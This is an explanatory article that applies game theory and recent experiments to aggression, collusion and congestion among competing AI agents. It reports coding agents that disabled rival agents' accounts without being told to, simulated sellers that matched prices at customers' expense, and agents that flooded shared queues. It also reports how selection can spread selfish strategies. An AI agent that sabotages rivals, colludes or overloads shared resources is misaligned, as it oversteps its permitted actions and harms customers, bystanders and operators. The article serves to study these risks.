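# Aggression and escalation among AI agents competing for shared resources

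## What counts as aggression between AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions over many steps on behalf of a user, a firm or another body, which researchers call the agent's principal. Agents set prices, bid in auctions, negotiate, queue for computing time and edit software, often competing with other principals' agents for the same customers, machines or files. This competition can turn into attacks, quiet cooperation at customers' expense, or congestion that nobody wanted. An observer who sees only the damage may struggle to tell which has happened.

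*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which many AI assistants share one rate-limited API, the channel through which a program requests a service from another program. Each assistant runs on a large language model (LLM) and works for a different user. An assistant can use the API heavily for its own user or hold back, and if too many use it heavily, the provider slows the service for everyone. The assistants do not know one another and cannot negotiate. They send requests too fast for users to approve each one, so a user controls only the general instruction.

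Game theory describes such a situation through payoffs, which are numbers for how well each agent does by its own objective. The public goods game, one of the games Willis and colleagues use, fits the shared API well enough. Suppose there are four assistants. Each one that holds back adds 2 units of good service, which all four split equally, and each one that uses the API heavily keeps 1 unit for itself. If all four hold back, each gets 2. If only one uses the API heavily, it gets 2.5 and the others get 1.5. If all four use it heavily, each gets 1.

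An assistant that holds back gives up 1 unit to create 2, but recovers only half a unit of those 2. Heavy use therefore leaves it better off whatever the others do. All four end up with 1 unit, and none can do better by changing only its own behaviour. A set of strategies with this property is called an equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium. Restraint is even less attractive in larger groups. Among 64 assistants, one that holds back recovers about 0.03 of a unit.

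### Aggression and its neighbours

Each heavy user in that example leaves the others worse off, but none is attacking anyone. Aggression between agents is an act that lowers a rival's payoff or access to a resource in order to gain an advantage. The word describes behaviour and doesn't imply anger or malice. Since nobody can inspect a program's motives directly, a workable check is to ask whether the act would still be worth doing if it left the rival as capable as before. Heavy use of the API isn't aggression by this test, because the assistant benefits from the service and gains nothing from delaying others. Sending junk requests in a rival's name so that the provider blocks the rival does count, because the only benefit comes from the damage.

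Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with a clear instance of aggression. Coding agents with incompatible tasks on one computer system disabled each other's accounts solely to lock their rivals out.

Hard competition can hurt a rival as much as aggression does. A seller that cuts its price takes customers from another seller, but it does so by making a better offer, and the other seller can respond with its own. Pricing below cost is harder to classify, but it counts as aggression if the seller can recover its losses only after the rival has left the market.

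AI agents can cause accidents without being rivals. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one version of GPT-3.5 on American driving conventions, under which drivers pull right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull left. When paired in simulated traffic, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, although neither gained anything from the blockage. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

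Overload occurs when total demand exceeds a resource's capacity. When Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth, the agents set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Overload also happens outside the laboratory. Willis and colleagues cite web crawlers collecting training data for language models, whose traffic accidentally knocked small code-hosting sites offline in a way that resembled a deliberate denial-of-service attack.

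Finally, collusion is coordination among competitors that benefits them at the expense of others. Anthropic's simulated sellers matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board, with no private channel between them. The sellers showed little aggression toward each other, but their coordination harmed their customers.

Hammond and colleagues instead classify the failures of multi-agent systems by whether the agents share an objective and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same objective, like the two drivers. Two agents that both want a prize only one can win do not have the same objective in this sense. Collusion is cooperation between agents that people want to compete. Conflict occurs in mixed-motive games, where the agents' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. Hammond and colleagues count an outcome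 of such a game as conflict if it is off the Pareto frontier, meaning that some other outcome would make at least one agent better off and none worse off.

Conflict in this sense includes much that is not aggression. The four assistants stuck at 1 unit each are in conflict because all could have had 2, although none attacked another. The definition also excludes some aggressive acts. If an agent locks out its only rival without expending anything and takes the whole resource, nobody can help the loser without taking something from the winner. The outcome is therefore on the Pareto frontier and does not count as conflict, however aggressive the act was, so a measure of total losses can overlook a successful attack.

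### When mutual harm lasts

Whether harm persists depends on the payoffs. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives numerical payoffs for two small games that show the difference. Each player either cooperates, which here means holding back, or defects, which means taking an advantage that leaves the other player worse off. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

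**Prisoner's Dilemma**

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

**Chicken**

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A player's best response is the action that gives it the highest score, given what the other player does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best response to a cooperator (4 instead of 3) and to a defector (1 instead of 0). Defecting is therefore dominant, meaning it is the best response to anything the other player might do. Both players defect and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player that switches to cooperating alone drops from 1 to 0, and it is the only equilibrium because defecting is dominant. The shared API is a many-player version of this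 game.

In Chicken, named after two drivers heading straight at each other, defecting is still the best response to a cooperator. But against a defector, a player gets 1 by yielding and 0 by holding firm, so mutual defection is not an equilibrium. The game has two equilibria in which exactly one player yields, and each player prefers the one in which the other yields. In a third equilibrium, each player defects at random half the time, so they collide in a quarter of encounters and average 2 each. Collisions can therefore recur in Chicken, but two agents that keep colliding are making a mistake that either could correct by yielding.

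The two tables differ only in what happens to a player facing a defector. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst result is to be the lone cooperator, whereas in Chicken, which biologists also call the snowdrift game, it is for both to defect. *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* links this difference to who benefits from cooperation. The benefit goes entirely to the opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but both players share it in Chicken. Two assistants using the API face a Prisoner's Dilemma if heavy use by both merely slows the service, and something closer to Chicken if it triggers a lockout that leaves both with nothing.

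Players who meet repeatedly may not play the single-round equilibrium. In 1950, the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game with the Prisoner's Dilemma structure one hundred times, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the pair did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, commented that repetition changes the game. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. With the payoffs above, a defector gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round, so cooperation is also an equilibrium if each round has at least a one-in-three chance of leading to another. Attackers can sustain a truce, and sellers a high price, for the same reason.

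### Three meanings of drift

To say that agents "drift" into aggression may refer to any of three processes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Escalation happens within one encounter, when each side answers the other with an act that does more harm or uses more resources. The underlying model stays the same. A coding agent that begins by restarting its own program and ends by locking its rivals out has escalated, even if it would begin just as mildly the next day.

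Hammond and colleagues distinguish non-adaptive agents, whose strategies stay fixed while their actions and surroundings vary, from adaptive agents, whose strategies change over repeated encounters under a learning rule. An adaptive pricing program may start with random prices and, after many thousands of rounds, arrive at a policy that no engineer wrote, so its later behaviour is hard to predict from its early behaviour.

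Selection can make the average agent more ruthless even if no single agent changes, because people copy, buy or retrain the agents that do well and drop the rest. Willis and colleagues simulated this in 2026 with 512 users. Three language models first wrote strategies as fixed computer code, some under instructions to favour the group and others to favour the user. After each set of games, every user compared results with a random peer and tended to copy the model and instruction that had earned more. In public goods games among four agents, 40% of users ended up with group-minded instructions, and total payoffs reached 65% of the distance from the worst possible result to the best. In groups of 64, only 11% of users ended up with group-minded instructions, and payoffs reached 4% of that distance. The simulated users had no brand loyalty and paid nothing to switch, so the results show the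 direction of the selection pressure but are little guide to how fast a real market would follow it.

### Separate agents and copies

Many multi-agent systems contain no rivals. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planner, an executor and a reviewer that write software together. Their roles differ, but they serve one goal. Under the paper's definition, an agent has its own objective if it can pursue that objective even against other agents or the system around it. Traders who each seek their own profit fit this definition, even though they all want the same kind of thing.

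Agents with separate objectives can still be copies of the same model. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) points out that many multi-agent systems consist of one model running several times under different prompts. Such copies tend to act alike. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a project to build a game, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment.

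Whether being identical helps agents depends on the game. Two perfect copies in identical circumstances can only reach outcomes in which both do the same thing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they get 3 each if they cooperate or 1 each if they defect, and Hammond and colleagues note that some decision theorists would have an agent cooperate because its copy will probably choose as it does. In Chicken, the copies cannot reach an equilibrium in which one yields and the other holds firm unless something, such as a role or a coin toss, distinguishes them. Agents from different developers may break this symmetry easily but then misread each other's conventions, as the two drivers did. Experiments on copies of one model are therefore weak evidence about a market in which each firm uses its own model, and Anthropic expects agents in real-world use to vary more than those in its tests.

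### Four questions for every experiment

Experiments on agents in competition differ so much in design that their headline results are hard to compare. Four questions make the comparison easier.

1. **Was the harmful act uninstructed?** An agent that attacks because its prompt told it to has demonstrated obedience. Some strategies in the 512-user simulation came from prompts with words such as "selfish" and "opportunistic", so they reveal little about what a model does without such a push. Anthropic gave its coding agents clashing tasks but no order to interfere with one another. Their sabotage was uninstructed, even though the researchers had arranged the clash.

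2. **Was a less harmful option available?** If a scenario allows only attack or defeat, an attack mostly reflects the scenario. The coding agents could leave messages for one another and ask for a human to step in, and in some runs they did.

3. **Did harm rise through interaction?** Answering this takes a comparison, either between early and late moves or between agents that meet a rival and agents that work alone. An agent that floods a queue from the first minute is not responding to anyone, however bad the result.

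4. **Would an agent lose by stopping alone?** In the Prisoner's Dilemma it would, falling from 1 to 0, and in Chicken it would gain, rising from 0 to 1. Few experiments with language models come with a tidy payoff table, so the answer is often an estimate. It matters a good deal for remedies. Where stopping alone is costly, better judgement in one agent will not end the harm, and someone has to change the payoffs, the rules or the promises that agents can make to each other.

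## When fighting over a resource pays, and which agents get copied

Animals of the same species compete for food, territory and mates, but they usually settle these contests by display or pushing, without serious injury. In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed an explanation based only on advantage to the individual, whereas some ethologists had thought that animals hold back to help their species survive. In Maynard Smith and Price's explanation, the payoff from fighting depends on how others fight. The same reasoning applies to software agents if people copy the agents that do well and drop the rest.

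According to *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023), the 1973 paper compared five strategies by computer simulation and favoured "retaliator", which displays harmlessly and fights only if its opponent does. The Hawk–Dove game, now the standard model of such contests, is simpler and came later, though many accounts credit it to the 1973 paper.

### The Hawk–Dove game

Two agents compete for a resource worth V. A hawk fights for it, and a dove gives way to a hawk. Two doves split the resource. Two hawks fight, and each has an even chance of winning the resource or suffering an injury that lowers its payoff by C. The table gives the row player's average payoff, first in terms of V and C and then for V = 4 and C = 10.

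| | Other plays hawk | Other plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 = −3 | V = 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 = 2 |

When C exceeds V, this game is Chicken with different payoffs. Neither a population of all doves nor one of all hawks can last, because a single hawk among doves gets 4 instead of 2, and a single dove among hawks gets 0 while the hawks average −3.

Suppose agents meet at random and a share x of them are hawks. A hawk then averages x(V − C)/2 + (1 − x)V, and a dove averages (1 − x)V/2, so the hawk's average minus the dove's is (V − Cx)/2. Hawks do better than doves when x is below V/C and worse when it is above, so the population settles at x = V/C, where both types average (V/2)(1 − V/C).

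With V = 4 and C = 10, 40% of agents are hawks. Two hawks meet in 16% of encounters, and the average payoff is 1.2, compared with 2 in a population of doves. Injuries account for the whole difference of 0.8, since each participant in a fight loses an average of 5 to injury. Fighting uses up 40% of the resource's value. Economists call this fraction dissipation, and in this game it always equals the share of hawks.

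Maynard Smith and Price also introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, a strategy that rare alternatives cannot displace once nearly everyone uses it. For a strategy to qualify, no alternative can earn more against it than it earns against itself. If an alternative earns exactly as much, the established strategy must earn more against the alternative than the alternative earns against itself.

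Playing hawk at random 40% of the time meets both conditions. Against this mixture, a pure hawk and a pure dove each earn 1.2, the same as the mixture itself, so the second condition applies. The mixture averages −1.2 against a pure hawk and 2.8 against a pure dove, which is better than the −3 a hawk gets against another hawk and the 2 a dove gets against another dove.

The same 40% rate of fighting can arise if two-fifths of agents always fight (pure hawks) and the rest never do (pure doves). Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (2026), in *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*, model populations that contain both types alongside agents that mix. An auditor who repeatedly tests a single AI agent would detect that it fights 40% of the time, but in a divided population the auditor would more likely than not pick a dove and see no fighting.

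### How copying changes the population

Replicator dynamics describe how a population reaches such a balance. A strategy's share grows if it earns more than the population average and shrinks if it earns less, at a speed proportional to the gap. For hawks:

*rate of change of x = x × (average hawk payoff − average payoff of the population)*

If 10% of agents are hawks in the example above, hawks average 3.3, doves average 1.8 and the whole population averages 1.95, so the share of hawks rises. If more than 40% are hawks, their share falls. This happens even if no agent understands the game. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) applies the same mathematics to strategies that spread by social learning, which is closer to how a user adopts an assistant that has worked well for a colleague.

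The equation assumes that people copy whatever does well on average. In *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics*, agents copy the partner they have just met if that partner did better. A dove that meets a hawk gets 0 and sees the hawk get 4, so it becomes a hawk. A hawk never does worse than a dove it meets, so it stays a hawk. The only stable state is a population of hawks, who average −3 in the example. A firm that replaces its agent with the one that just beat it follows this second rule, and may help to spread an agent that leaves everyone worse off.

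### Scarcity and cheap injuries

Scarcity raises V because each unit of a resource becomes worth more to whoever gets it. Other circumstances lower C. The table shows both effects.

| V | C | Hawks | Meetings that end in a fight | Average payoff | Average if all were doves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 40% | 16% | 1.2 | 2 |
| 8 | 10 | 80% | 64% | 0.8 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 80% | 64% | 0.4 | 2 |
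| 4 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 2 |

Doubling the value of the resource from 4 to 8 quadruples the number of fights and lowers the average agent's payoff. Less severe injuries also increase fighting. The loss is greatest when the harm from an injury (C) equals the value of the resource, because everyone fights and the injuries cancel out the winnings. If C falls further, everyone still fights but the damage is smaller. Hawk is then the best response to both hawks and doves, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma.

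Software agents may often face a low C. If an agent loses a fight over a server and its operator can restart it within seconds, the injury is a short delay. A blocked account, lost data or a lawsuit is far more serious. But these harms deter an agent only if they count in the objective it pursues or lead people to stop using it, and damage to bystanders does neither.

An agent's prospects after losing also matter. Leimar and McNamara conclude that animals fight dangerously when the loser would gain little by surviving. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death because at most one can inherit the colony. Male fig wasps injure each other more severely in species where fewer females emerge in each fig. An AI agent that exists for a single task and has no later dealings with its rivals is in a similar position, although its operator may have to deal with those rivals again.

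### Ownership and repeated meetings

Agents can avoid many fights if they share a convention about who yields. The "bourgeois" strategy plays hawk when it already holds the resource and dove when it arrives second. Suppose the resource is worth V = 4, losing a fight subtracts C = 10, and each agent is the owner in half of its meetings. Bourgeois agents never fight each other, and each averages 2. A lone hawk among them gets 4 when it is the owner but averages −3 when it is the intruder, for an overall average of 0.5. A lone dove averages 1. Since both earn less than the bourgeois agents, neither can spread.

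The convention depends on injuries being severe. If C is only 2, the lone hawk averages 2.5 and does better than the agents that respect ownership. Both sides must also agree on who the owner is. Computer systems can record this with a file lock or a time-stamped reservation. But if both agents believe they hold the resource in a tenth of their meetings, their average drops from 2 to 1.5.

*Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* explains that, in the basic game, a convention in which owners always give way to intruders is just as stable as one in which intruders give way to owners, though the first hardly occurs in nature.

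Even among animals, it is unclear how much the convention alone explains why owners win. In an early field experiment, a researcher netted male speckled wood butterflies and released them after another male had occupied their patch of sunlight. The new occupant won every time, as the theory predicted. But in later observations, owners that left and came back typically regained their patch. Leimar and McNamara think owners usually win because they are stronger or value the territory more.

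Repeated meetings can also discourage attacks. Suppose two agents play dove until one attacks, after which the victim plays hawk in every later meeting. With V = 4 and C = 10, the attacker gains 2 once, then does best to yield, losing 2 in each later meeting compared with continued sharing. Attacking therefore brings no net gain if the chance of another meeting is at least one in two. With C = 2, the attacker would fight back and lose only 1 per meeting, so the chance would have to be at least two in three. Retaliation is thus a weaker deterrent when the harm from injury (C) is low.

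### Language models under selection

Researchers have run several evolutionary tournaments with language models, mostly using the Prisoner's Dilemma. Hawk–Dove has the same structure when the resource is worth more than the harm from an injury. Defecting in these tournaments usually brings a direct gain, so the results are mostly about exploitation and less about aggression in the strict sense.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) describes seven tournaments. Most started with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic hand-written strategies and two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Google. One classic strategy was tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats its opponent's last move. All players met in each of five phases. After each phase, a strategy's number of copies changed with the square of its score relative to the average.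 The language models' prompts included an instruction to maximise their total score and the probability that a match would end after each round.

With the payoffs in these tournaments, cooperation is worthwhile only if the chance of the game ending after each round is 50% or less. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved accordingly, cooperating in 85% of moves when that chance was 10% and in 2% when it was 75%. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88% of moves when the chance was 10% and in 96% when it was 75%.

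In the 75% tournament, GPT-4o mini died out by the third phase, while Gemini grew from 2 copies to 16. The only other survivor was a version of tit-for-tat that opens by defecting. Gemini's average score was 2.21 per move, hardly more than GPT-4o mini's 2.17, probably because Gemini spent the later phases playing other defectors.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each main condition only once, on models that are now old. Their update rule also rounded the number of copies of each strategy to a whole number. When the chance of ending was 25%, the population with the newer models did not change in five phases, which they took as a sign of balance. But a strategy with two copies had to score about 12% above average to gain a third, so rounding may have hidden a slow trend.

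Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that selection can raise or lower average payoffs, depending on the rules. They told six language models to maximise their own points in four games, then let the higher-scoring models become more common over 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics. Payoffs were scaled so that 0 is the result when everyone defects and 1 is the result when everyone cooperates. In single-round games, selection lowered the average payoff from 0.07 to 0.02. When the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round, it raised the average from 0.59 to 0.99.

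### Tipping points

A rare hawk does well because most of its opponents yield. If opponents retaliate, a rare hawk does badly, and aggression may pay only once it is common. Whether aggression spreads then depends heavily on the starting mix of strategies.

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which GPT-4o then turned into code. The models wrote 25 strategies for each of three attitudes: aggressive, cooperative and neutral. Each simulated population had 12 players, each with one attitude, who drew a new strategy of that attitude for every match. After all the players had played each other, the program cloned one player, favouring those with high scores, and removed another at random. It repeated this until only one attitude was left.

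When 12 players started with four of each attitude, the population became entirely aggressive in 4% to 19% of runs, depending on the model and the style of prompt. If attitudes made no difference, this would happen in a third of runs. When 8 of the 12 started out aggressive, the population became entirely aggressive in 66% of runs for GPT-4o and 36% for Claude with the basic prompt, compared with 67% expected by chance.

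The payoffs for GPT-4o show why the starting mix mattered. Against a cooperative opponent, an aggressive strategy averaged 2.09 per round and a cooperative one averaged 3.00. Against an aggressive opponent, the aggressive strategy averaged 1.81 and the cooperative one 1.55. In a population with eight aggressive players, both strategies would therefore average about 1.94, which fits the observed result that neither had an advantage. With more than eight aggressive players, the aggressive strategy averages more than the cooperative one.

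These results also depend on the copying rule. An aggressive GPT-4o strategy outscored the cooperative opponents it met by 2.09 to 1.55. If players copied whoever had just beaten them, aggression would spread even if few players started out aggressive, although cooperators earn more when they play each other.

Aggressive agents do better when moves are sometimes made by mistake. When each move had a 10% chance of flipping, aggressive agents took over in 15% to 37% of the runs that began with equal numbers of each type. Willis and colleagues suggest that accidental defections disguise deliberate ones, so victims have less reason to retaliate.

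In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment on four newer models, with 500 runs per condition. When agent types started in equal numbers, aggressive agents took over in 2% to 27% of runs without mistakes and 14% to 40% of runs with them. When aggressive agents started in the majority and mistakes were included, they took over in 52% to 77% of runs, mostly near or below the 67% expected by chance. Each model's results rest on one set of 75 strategies per prompt style. Models from the same provider wrote and coded these strategies, so differences between providers may partly reflect coding ability.

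Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its own strategy made aggressive strategies more successful. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate of aggressive takeovers when starting from an aggressive majority rose from 12% to 59%. But the rewritten strategies did less harm to one another. Two aggressive players averaged a payoff of 2.43 per round instead of 1.00, not far below the 3 from full cooperation. Counting "aggressive" takeovers can therefore exaggerate the damage.

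An older experiment suggests a similar tipping point. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play the Donor Game, in which a donor can give up some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. Donors saw a short record of how the recipient and its earlier partners had behaved. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote strategies after reading those of the survivors. The experiment ran for ten generations and was repeated five times for each model.

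Cooperation grew in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In those three, the first generation gave away an average of 50% to 54% of its resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Five runs are too few to locate any threshold of starting generosity above which cooperation grows. New Claude agents also tended to be more generous than the survivors they learned from, so some of the growth may come from how Claude rewrites strategies rather than from selection. Resources declined over the generations in all five runs with GPT-4o, and Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement.

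In another version, donors could spend some of their resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. This penalty can discourage free-riding, but because only the richer half survived, donors could also use it to attack a rival and push it below the cut. Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. Claude agents used it in 0.06% of encounters and ended up richer than without the option, although their results varied widely between runs.

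### Group size and the choice of model

In a two-player game, a victim can retaliate against the player that harmed it. But an assistant sharing an API with dozens of anonymous users can at most see how many others limited their use. If it retaliates by using the service more heavily, it harms everyone, including those who limited their use.

In their 2026 simulation of 512 users, Willis and colleagues found much less cooperation in groups of 64 than in groups of four. They also simulated two games besides public goods. In the collective risk game, each player keeps or contributes 1 unit, and everyone receives 2 if at least half contribute.

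In the common-pool game, players take from a stock that regrows. With four players and a stock of 16, a restrained player takes 2 and a greedy one takes 4. If all four show restraint, the remaining 8 grow back to 16, but if all four are greedy, they take the whole stock in one round and it never regrows.

Three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, wrote 9,216 strategies across the three games. The simulation ran for 2,000 generations and 100 repetitions. The table shows the averages over the last 100 generations for the two additional games.

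| Game | Group size | Users with group-minded instructions | Total payoff (0% = worst possible, 100% = best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% |

Small groups help because some of them, by luck, consist entirely of group-minded agents. If half of all agents are group-minded, this happens in about one in 16 groups of four, and those groups do well enough for others to copy them. It practically never happens in groups of 64.

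Selection acted on models as well as instructions, but no model was the most common in every game. In groups of 64, GPT-5.4 Mini with selfish instructions accounted for 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game. In the common-pool game, Claude Haiku 4.5 with selfish instructions was the most common, at 38%.

The simulated users had only a moderate tendency to copy more successful peers. A user who compared results with a peer switched to the peer's choice half the time when they had done equally well, and 73% of the time when the peer had done better by the largest possible margin. Willis and colleagues also tried a stronger rule, under which the largest gap led to a switch 98% of the time. In public goods games among four agents, the stronger rule cut the group-minded share from 40% to 18%, while a weaker rule raised it to 53%. Large groups did poorly under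 every rule.

The instructions did not reliably predict behaviour. Under the stronger rule, only 12% of users in the four-player common-pool game had group-minded instructions, yet total payoffs rose to 94%. Most users had switched to Gemini with selfish instructions, and its selfish strategies preserved the stock in groups of four. In groups of 64, even Gemini's group-minded strategies reached only about half of the possible range. A developer who tests a model in small groups could therefore get a misleadingly good result.

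### From simulated copying to deployment

Vallinder and Hughes offer two ways to interpret a new generation. Users may switch to a more successful agent, or a provider may replace the model or prompt behind an agent that is doing badly. Both differ somewhat from biological reproduction, in which offspring inherit a strategy. A user copies a product and perhaps an instruction, without knowing what strategy will result. A provider can change the model for all its customers at once, whereas replicator dynamics describe gradual change.

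Which agents get copied also depends on what the people choosing them can see. Users may care about price, speed or familiarity, and they rarely know how much a competitor's agent earned. Companies can withdraw a profitable agent because it harms others, and platforms can ban it. These simulations leave out such interventions, which could slow or reverse the spread of aggression. Competitive pressure could also be stronger than in the simulations, for example where firms rank agents by profit every day.

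Selection can produce results that nobody intended. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic problems to populations of 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different system prompts. New agents with altered copies of successful agents' prompts replaced those that went bankrupt. In one market, agents earned 100 units for any answer and paid 1 unit for each token, or fragment of text, that they produced. An agent using the initial average of 309 tokens would go bankrupt in the fifth round.

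Over 25 rounds, average use in this market fell to 160 tokens and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, though nobody rewarded wrong answers. In a market that fined errors, accuracy rose to 94%. The agents did not know the payment rules and received no feedback, so they could not have planned these changes.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control in which they removed agents at random, and accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The rise could be due to chance, but it may mean that rewriting prompts improves them even without selection. Aggression might spread in the same indirect way if it tends to accompany something customers pay for, such as speed or persistence. The arithmetic experiment shows such side effects are possible but did not test for aggression.

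Another problem is that the researchers asked for much of the aggression. Willis and colleagues in 2025 and Zúñiga Bolívar put a fixed number of aggressive players into each population. Their results show how aggression fares once it is present, but not how often users would request it or models would adopt it unprompted. Training can reduce how many aggressive strategies models produce. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write one for a scenario about academic colleagues, so the researchers had to change the scenario to commercial engineering.

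Trained models may also respond to incentives differently from an evolving population. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compares the two as the stakes rise. The evolutionary model moved toward defection, while five language models taken together became more cooperative. The comparison is only descriptive, because the evolutionary model consists of competing rules while the language models are fixed. Still, it suggests that we can't reliably use today's models to predict what prolonged selection would produce, or evolutionary theory to predict how today's models behave.

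A cooperative model also doesn't guarantee cooperative agents, because users can redirect it with a short instruction. In the 2026 study, Willis and colleagues tested each public goods strategy against every possible sequence of opponents' moves in a short four-player game. GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies cooperated 67% of the time under group-minded instructions and 9% under selfish ones. Claude Haiku 4.5's strategies cooperated 68% and 8% of the time, respectively.

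## Waiting contests, spending races and threats to hold firm

A fight in the Hawk–Dove game causes a fixed loss and ends in one round, but in many other contests the players decide as they go how much to lose. Each waits, spends or takes risks, hoping the other will give up, and the losses can match or exceed the value of the prize even if nobody miscalculates or attacks a rival.

### Waiting for a rival to quit

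Suppose two agents each need sole use of a server, and each keeps its job open, waiting for the other to withdraw. The server is worth V to either agent, and each loses 1 unit of payoff per minute of waiting. The first to quit gets nothing. Game theorists call this a war of attrition, and Maynard Smith used it in the 1970s to model animals that display at each other until one leaves.

In the equilibrium where both agents behave alike, each quits at a random time. If one always quit after 20 minutes, the other would wait slightly longer. If one were sure to stay until waiting had cost more than the server was worth, the other would leave at once. Staying another minute costs 1 and brings V if the rival quits during that minute, so an agent is indifferent between staying and leaving when its rival's chance of quitting is 1/V per minute.

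With V = 60, each agent has a one-in-60 chance of quitting per minute. The contest ends when either agent quits, so it ends at twice that rate and lasts V/2, or 30 minutes, on average. Each agent loses one unit of value per minute until then, so together they lose an average of V, the entire value of the server. Dissipation is 100%, compared with 40% in the main Hawk–Dove example, and each agent's average net gain is 0, the same as if it had not competed.

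Some of these contests last much longer than average. In 37% of all contests, the two agents together spend more time than the server is worth, and in 14%, each agent does so alone. Waiting this long can still be rational, because quitting cannot recover the time already spent, and an agent faces the same choice after an hour as it did at the start.

Reducing what agents spend per minute of waiting does not reduce the waste. If they spend half as much per minute, each agent quits at half the rate, the contest lasts twice as long and total spending is still V. Software agents can often wait while spending very little, so their standoffs may be long, and anyone else who needs the server has to wait too.

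If the two agents value the server differently, the one that values it more can be less likely to get it. Suppose the server is worth 100 to the first agent and 50 to the second. Each agent must quit at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and quitting, so the first quits at a rate of 1/50 and the second at 1/100. The first agent therefore gets the server only a third of the time. The game also has equilibria in which one agent leaves immediately because it expects the other never to quit. These equilibria waste nothing, and a queue number or a coin toss can select one of them.

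### The dollar auction

*The Dollar Auction game* (Shubik, 1971) describes a contest in which players compete with bids instead of time. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay its bid and gets nothing. The auctioneer profits once the top two bids add up to more than a dollar, for example at 50 and 55 cents.

*Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (Conversable Economist, 2011) describes a point in the auction where one player has bid 95 cents and the other $1. The trailing player loses 95 cents by stopping but only 5 cents if a bid of $1.05 wins. The other player then faces the same choice. If bids rise in steps of 5 cents, overtaking the leader always costs another 10 cents and wins a dollar if the leader stops. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile whenever the leader has at least a 10% chance of stopping, no matter how high the bids are.

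Shubik and his colleagues played the dollar auction at parties. He recommended a large crowd in high spirits, because people then don't start to calculate until at least two bids have been made. He also conjectured that the auction could bring in more than the prize was worth in equilibrium. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017) disproved this in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*. In some equilibria, two bidders escalate until they have paid the full value of the prize on average, but no equilibrium has a higher expected payment. An auctioneer who regularly collects more than a dollar is therefore profiting from bidders' mistakes.

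Ødegaard and Zheng also found equilibria in which three bidders stay in the contest and the lowest bidder repeatedly jumps above the top two. All three keep some of the prize's value. A third competitor can therefore reduce the waste, which is the opposite of what happens when players choose their spending in advance.

### Spending races

In a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, each player decides once how much to spend, and its chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If a player spends x and its rivals together spend Y, then:

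*expected payoff = V × x/(x + Y) − x*

The player does best where one more unit of spending raises its expected winnings by 1, which happens when VY/(x + Y)² = 1. With n equal players, Y is (n − 1)x, so each spends V(n − 1)/n² and together they spend V(n − 1)/n. The table gives the results for a prize of 100.

| Players | Spending by each | Total spending | Average net gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
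| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

Adding players lowers what each one spends but raises the total. With ten players, each spends 9 for a one-in-ten chance of winning 100.

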